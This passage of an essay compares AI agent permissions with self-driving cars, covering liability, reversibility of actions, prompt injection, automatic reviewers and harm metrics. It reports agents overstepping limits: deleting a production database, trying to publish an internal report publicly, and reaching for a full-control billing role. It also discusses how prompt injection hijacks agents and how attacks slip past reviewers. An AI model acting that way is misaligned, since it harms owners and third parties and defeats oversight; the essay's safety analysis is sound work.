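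Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had signed nothing. The car-rental firms are their nearest equivalent in the PocketOS case, since they lost their bookings because a supplier used an agent. Their obvious claim would be against PocketOS. Suing the agent's developer would be harder, because US courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people who have no contract with the defendant. Claims for physical injury don't face that obstacle, so a verdict like the one against Tesla may not help the rental firms much.

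A business is also unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024 after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only gave bad information, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that cancels a customer's booking.

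If a user clicks "yes" on a command that deletes a folder, the developer can point to that decision. With auto-approval, that defence is weaker if the developer's own reviewer allowed the command under a default the developer chose. The developer could reply that the user gave a vague instruction, handed over a powerful token or ignored advice to check production changes. As with the Florida crash, a court might divide the fault, although a liability cap could limit what the user receives.

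The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give European consumers a stronger claim against manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and doesn't let manufacturers exclude their liability by contract. It covers the destruction of data, but only data that people don't use for professional purposes. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim compensation, but a company that lost its customer database the same way would have to rely on its contract or other law.

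## Where the parallel fails

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and later became a heavy user of coding agents, thinks the two technologies have a lot in common. But eight differences complicate his comparison. Some make wider permissions safer for an agent than for a car, and others make them more dangerous.

### Karpathy's slider and the march of nines

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy described an "autonomy slider". In the code editor Cursor, a programmer can accept a suggested completion, ask for changes to a selected passage, have the AI change a whole file, or let it work across the entire project. He said Tesla's Autopilot had a slider too, because it took on more and more tasks for the driver during his five years there. He advised developers to build partly autonomous products, keep the AI "on the leash" and move the slider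 over time.

His caution goes back to 2013, when a friend who worked at Waymo took him for a half-hour ride around Palo Alto. The car needed no help, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, in remarks quoted by Electrek (2025), he said that "we haven't actually solved the problem".

In October 2025 Karpathy gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a fuller explanation, which he called the "march of nines". Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work, and a demonstration needs only 90%. For software in serious use, at least, he rejected the common argument that cars need more nines because their mistakes do more harm. A self-driving car can injure or kill people, he said, but a coding mistake could leak hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he called the possible damage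 from software "almost unbounded".

He said all this before he joined Anthropic, which he did in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

The slider image obscures who moves the slider. In Cursor, as he described it, the programmer chooses a position for each task. Tesla extended the range itself over several years and sent drivers the new positions in software updates. A developer that makes an automatic reviewer the default is moving the slider for its users, much as Tesla did.

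### An agent can wait for an answer

A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so it can't pause while the driver considers a lane change, whereas an agent can wait at a permission prompt for days. Stopping is also safer for an agent than for a car, which can become a hazard when it stops. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise robotaxis that had lost contact with their operations centre. An agent that stops halfway through converting a database could also cause problems, but most of an agent's work can stop between any two steps.

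Widening an agent's permissions is safer than widening a car's, because the developer can still require confirmation for the few actions that need it, and the only drawback is delay.

The advantage ends once the action begins. An alert driver can steer back during the few seconds a car takes to change lanes, but an agent's command may finish before anyone can press stop, as PocketOS's nine-second deletion did.

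Agents also produce work faster than people can check it. Karpathy complained in his talk that an agent can generate a thousand lines of new code at once, and he still has to check them for bugs and security holes. The agent can be paused while he reads the code, but he may not want to read it.

### What can be undone

Nobody can undo a collision, but much of an agent's work leaves an earlier version to restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by what recovery would take. Actions in the mildest class, such as reading a file, affect nothing outside the agent. The table sorts six common actions into the other four classes.

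| Action | Class | What recovery involves |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file under version control | Restorable | Going back to the last saved version |
| Start a rented server | Compensable | Shutting it down and paying for the time used |
| Delete a production database that has backups | Hard to recover | Somebody restores it, perhaps without the newest entries |
| Pay an invoice | Hard to recover, or irreversible once settled | Asking the bank or the recipient for the money back |
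| Email a customer | Irreversible | Sending a correction |
| Post a password on a public website | Irreversible | Changing the password, perhaps after someone has used it |

Some of these entries are debatable. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. A cancellation can correct the wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure when a patient's diagnosis is sent to the wrong address.

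Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent responsible must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup can meet the first condition but not the third, which is why deleting a leaked file doesn't end the leak.

Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work every time, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it. In another test, deleting a table the agent had created returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent's change, but also deleted a row that had since been added to the table.

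The class can depend on details that the user doesn't see. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings. The results matched their own draft list for only 75 of the tools.

Irreversible actions do seem to be rare. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged this from individual calls, so the figure is a rough estimate. If such actions were spread randomly across calls, an agent making 100 calls would still have a 55% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice they probably cluster, because a customer-service agent may send an email on every job while a coding agent may go weeks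 without sending one.

The best argument for giving agents wider permissions than cars is that more of an agent's actions can be undone. A developer can let an agent edit tracked files freely and still require approval for payments.

Some jobs consist largely of actions that are hard to reverse. Airline customers, for example, want their bookings changed even when the change is final. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed change before it happens. The gate scores each undo step from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8. On simulated airline bookings, four of six models did better with the gate. But across airline, retail and telecoms work, only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain improved, and the model that had been best at airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure task completion,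 not prevented harm, so the gate may still have been worth having.

Developers could build better ways to recover, but they have made little progress. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that very few of them can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion.

### The range of possible actions

A car encounters many different situations but can respond in only a few ways, by steering, braking or accelerating. An agent with a command line can do anything its credentials allow, including things nobody thought to forbid.

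An agent that can't complete a step may find a workaround its user would never have considered, whereas a car that can't reach its exit drives on to the next one and arrives a few minutes later. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. An automatic reviewer blocked both attempts.

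This makes wider permissions more dangerous with agents than with driver assistance, because a person who approves a task knows little about which actions will follow. Karpathy made a similar point when he told Patel that software engineering has "more surface area" than driving. Users also can't rely on an agent to notice when it has gone too far. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

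An owner can restrict an AI agent far more tightly than a carmaker can restrict a car. An agent with a read-only access token can't delete anything through that token, whereas any car that can drive through a town can hit somebody. Driverless cars also suggest that limits work. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) argues that they became practical through defined operating areas, testing and safe fallbacks, not through better driving software alone. An agent's owner can set much narrower limits than a car's operating area, but has to know which limits the job needs.

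### Attackers

Other road users make mistakes, but very few try to make a car crash. People have immobilised Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy mentioned this to Patel as the kind of reaction to expect with agents too. But a prankster has to walk up to each car and gains nothing beyond stopping it. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page can reach every agent that reads it, and may be able to use those agents' permissions to steal data or money.

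Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 why prompt injection is hard to fix. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping the text separate from the command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text it is given, whoever wrote it. The NCSC saw a good chance that nobody will ever properly solve the problem, according to The Record. Nolan (2025) reports a similar admission from OpenAI in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

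Even so, developers have made these attacks harder. Anthropic says Claude Code scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. The reviewer then checks what the agent tries to do next.

This arrangement withstood every attack in the July 2026 Trajectory Labs evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned. The evaluation ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with Auto-review, so a reviewer seems to help a more vulnerable model considerably.

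The Claude result is good, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the highest plausible success rate at 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting until something works. It also tested both companies' agents with its own browser connection, without the safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions.

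Attackers make wide permissions more dangerous for agents than for cars, and they make past evidence less reliable. They can adapt to exploit a weakness in an agent, whereas roads don't change in response to flaws in a car's software. The risk varies between agents, because an attacker needs one that reads text from strangers and can also do something valuable. An agent that summarises web pages but can't log in anywhere, send anything or change files is a poor target. However, the agents people most want to leave running usually both read text from strangers and can do something valuable to an attacker.

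### Many agents and one shared fault

A Level 2 driver supervises one car, but a programmer who runs four agents and watches one at a time leaves each unwatched three-quarters of the time on average. Giving agents wider permissions is therefore more dangerous when they are run this way, unless each agent has limits that hold without a supervisor.

The parallel does hold for software faults that recur across many users, because car fleets have them too. Cummings gives the example of a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023 because its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Any other car with the same software could have made the same mistake.

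Even so, each car would have had to come up behind such a bus. A malicious web page or a bad update to an automatic reviewer could affect thousands of agents across companies and countries in an afternoon. Replacing many people's checks with one reviewer also makes the errors more alike, because copies of a reviewer will tend to miss the same dangerous commands, whereas developers who read the commands will miss different ones.

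A developer has to find and fix a shared fault only once. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past its reviewer, and Anthropic made changes. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. No training course improves thousands of drivers that quickly. Carmakers can also send out a fix, but it can't undo crashes that have already happened.

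### Counting the harm

Crashes per mile is an imperfect measure, since a mile of empty highway is safer than a mile of city streets, but the mile is a standard unit. Agent developers have no agreed equivalent. They could count harmful actions per tool call, session, hour or finished job, and the choice can reverse which of two agents looks safer.

Suppose two agents each delete the wrong file once in every 100 jobs, but one makes 20 tool calls per job and the other makes 200. The first deletes a wrong file once every 2,000 calls, and the second once every 20,000. The second agent looks ten times safer per call, even though a customer who gives either agent 100 jobs loses one file.

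Anthropic had this problem in its February study. It could count its business customers' tool calls but not their sessions, so agents that make many calls carried more weight in the sample. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls, but it couldn't see whether somebody checked the work later in a customer's own system. The study also covered only Anthropic's models.

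There is no common measure of harm from AI agents and no general duty to report it, so when a developer widens an agent's permissions, outsiders cannot tell whether more goes wrong. This makes each expansion riskier for agents than for cars, where regulators at least have crash counts to debate.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* points out that engineers can check a program's behaviour with cheap, reliable tests and simulators, which carmakers could never fully do. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs and worked out when different permission rules would have interrupted them. A rule that separated reading from writing would have prompted the user 1,895 times in 1,209 harmless runs and caught 18 of the 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A rule that also checked for possible leaks after the agent had read any data would have caught all 29, with only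 nine more prompts.

All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. A rule based only on what an agent changes would miss such leaks. The exercise can't show how much harm either rule would prevent in real use, or how the agents would have behaved after a refusal. But it compared permission rules before any user was exposed to them, and Tesla had no comparably easy way to do this for lane changes.

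### Who gets hurt

Most agent mistakes result in lost time, money or data, while a driving mistake can kill. A pedestrian hit by a car never agreed to share the road with unfinished software, whereas a programmer who loses an afternoon's work to an agent chose to use it, set its permissions and can decide whether the convenience was worth it. For work like the programmer's, wider permissions are safer for agents than for cars.

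The argument weakens when the agent handles other people's affairs. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) points out that a system can help one person while working against another. Its example is an agent that moderates a website and deletes comments against the commenters' wishes. The website's owner, not the commenters, chose the agent.

Software engineering accounts for only about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Agents also retrieved patients' medical records, and a few appeared to move containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, although Anthropic can't rule out that some of this activity was simulated. A mistake in either setting could hurt someone who had never heard of the agent.

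People harmed online may also never learn the cause. A pedestrian hit by a car knows what happened, but someone whose bank details leaked through an agent's mistake may see only a strange payment months later, with nothing to connect it to the agent. Developers will hear fewer complaints about such harm, so they will have less reason to tighten the permissions that allowed it.

### How quickly the evidence ages

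In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that the coding agents he used still felt like elementary-school students. By February 2026 he had changed his mind, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal.

Figures on prompt injection have gone out of date just as fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reported that targeted attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 more than three times in ten. About seven months later, Trajectory Labs recorded no successes against newer Claude models in auto mode. The tests differed, so the gap doesn't measure the improvement, but treating the older figure as typical now would probably exaggerate the danger.

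Evidence of safety goes out of date as well. The runs Waghmare and Sufi replayed for their November 2026 paper came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but it may also attempt things the old one never tried. Permissions tend to stay as the user set them, so someone who clicked "always allow" after watching one model for a month may soon have a different model acting under the same rule.

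AI agents change faster than cars. Cars change through updates too, but a car keeps its brakes and most of its sensors for years, and a European authority can require evidence before a major change. The faster pace makes it more dangerous to give agents wide permissions, because a permission can easily stay in place after the evidence that justified it is out of date.

Developers can reply that they can repeat their tests for every new model, often within days. Some findings also don't depend on the model. People will probably tire of harmless prompts whichever agent sends them, and even a better agent can't recall an email that a customer has read.

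### How many nines an agent needs

Karpathy is right about the worst case. A leak of millions of people's records would be irreversible, would harm people who had no say in it and could do more damage than any single car crash. He also excluded casual projects, where a mistake matters little. His comparison is weaker for the cases in between, because an agent needs fewer nines of reliability when its mistakes can be undone.

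Suppose an agent gets one action in 100 wrong. If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible and it errs on those as often as on the rest, one action in 12,500 is both wrong and irreversible. So 99% of its actions are correct, and about 99.99% are either correct or reversible. That improvement comes from version control and backups, not from a better model. Most driving errors don't end in a crash either, but that depends on luck and on how other drivers react, whereas an agent's developer can identify many of the irreversible actions beforehand and keep a check on them.

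Agents also make mistakes more often than drivers at the same level of reliability, because they work faster. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, which takes years to drive, while a coding agent produces output constantly and would get through the equivalent work much sooner. At 1,000 actions a day, the agent in this example would make an irreversible mistake about every 12 days. A company with 50 such agents would have about four a day. Most might be clumsy emails rather than lost databases, but someone would have to deal with them.

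The assumption that mistakes are spread evenly fails when there is an attacker, because the attacker will aim for the payment or the leak. The discount then largely disappears, and Karpathy's comparison with self-driving is at its strongest. The comparison is much more apt for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can spend money than for one that edits a backed-up project inside a sandbox.

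Karpathy also accepted that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, so he expected software agents to spread faster than self-driving cars. If he is right, agents will reach many more users before their developers have had the years of practice that carmakers needed for each additional nine of reliability.
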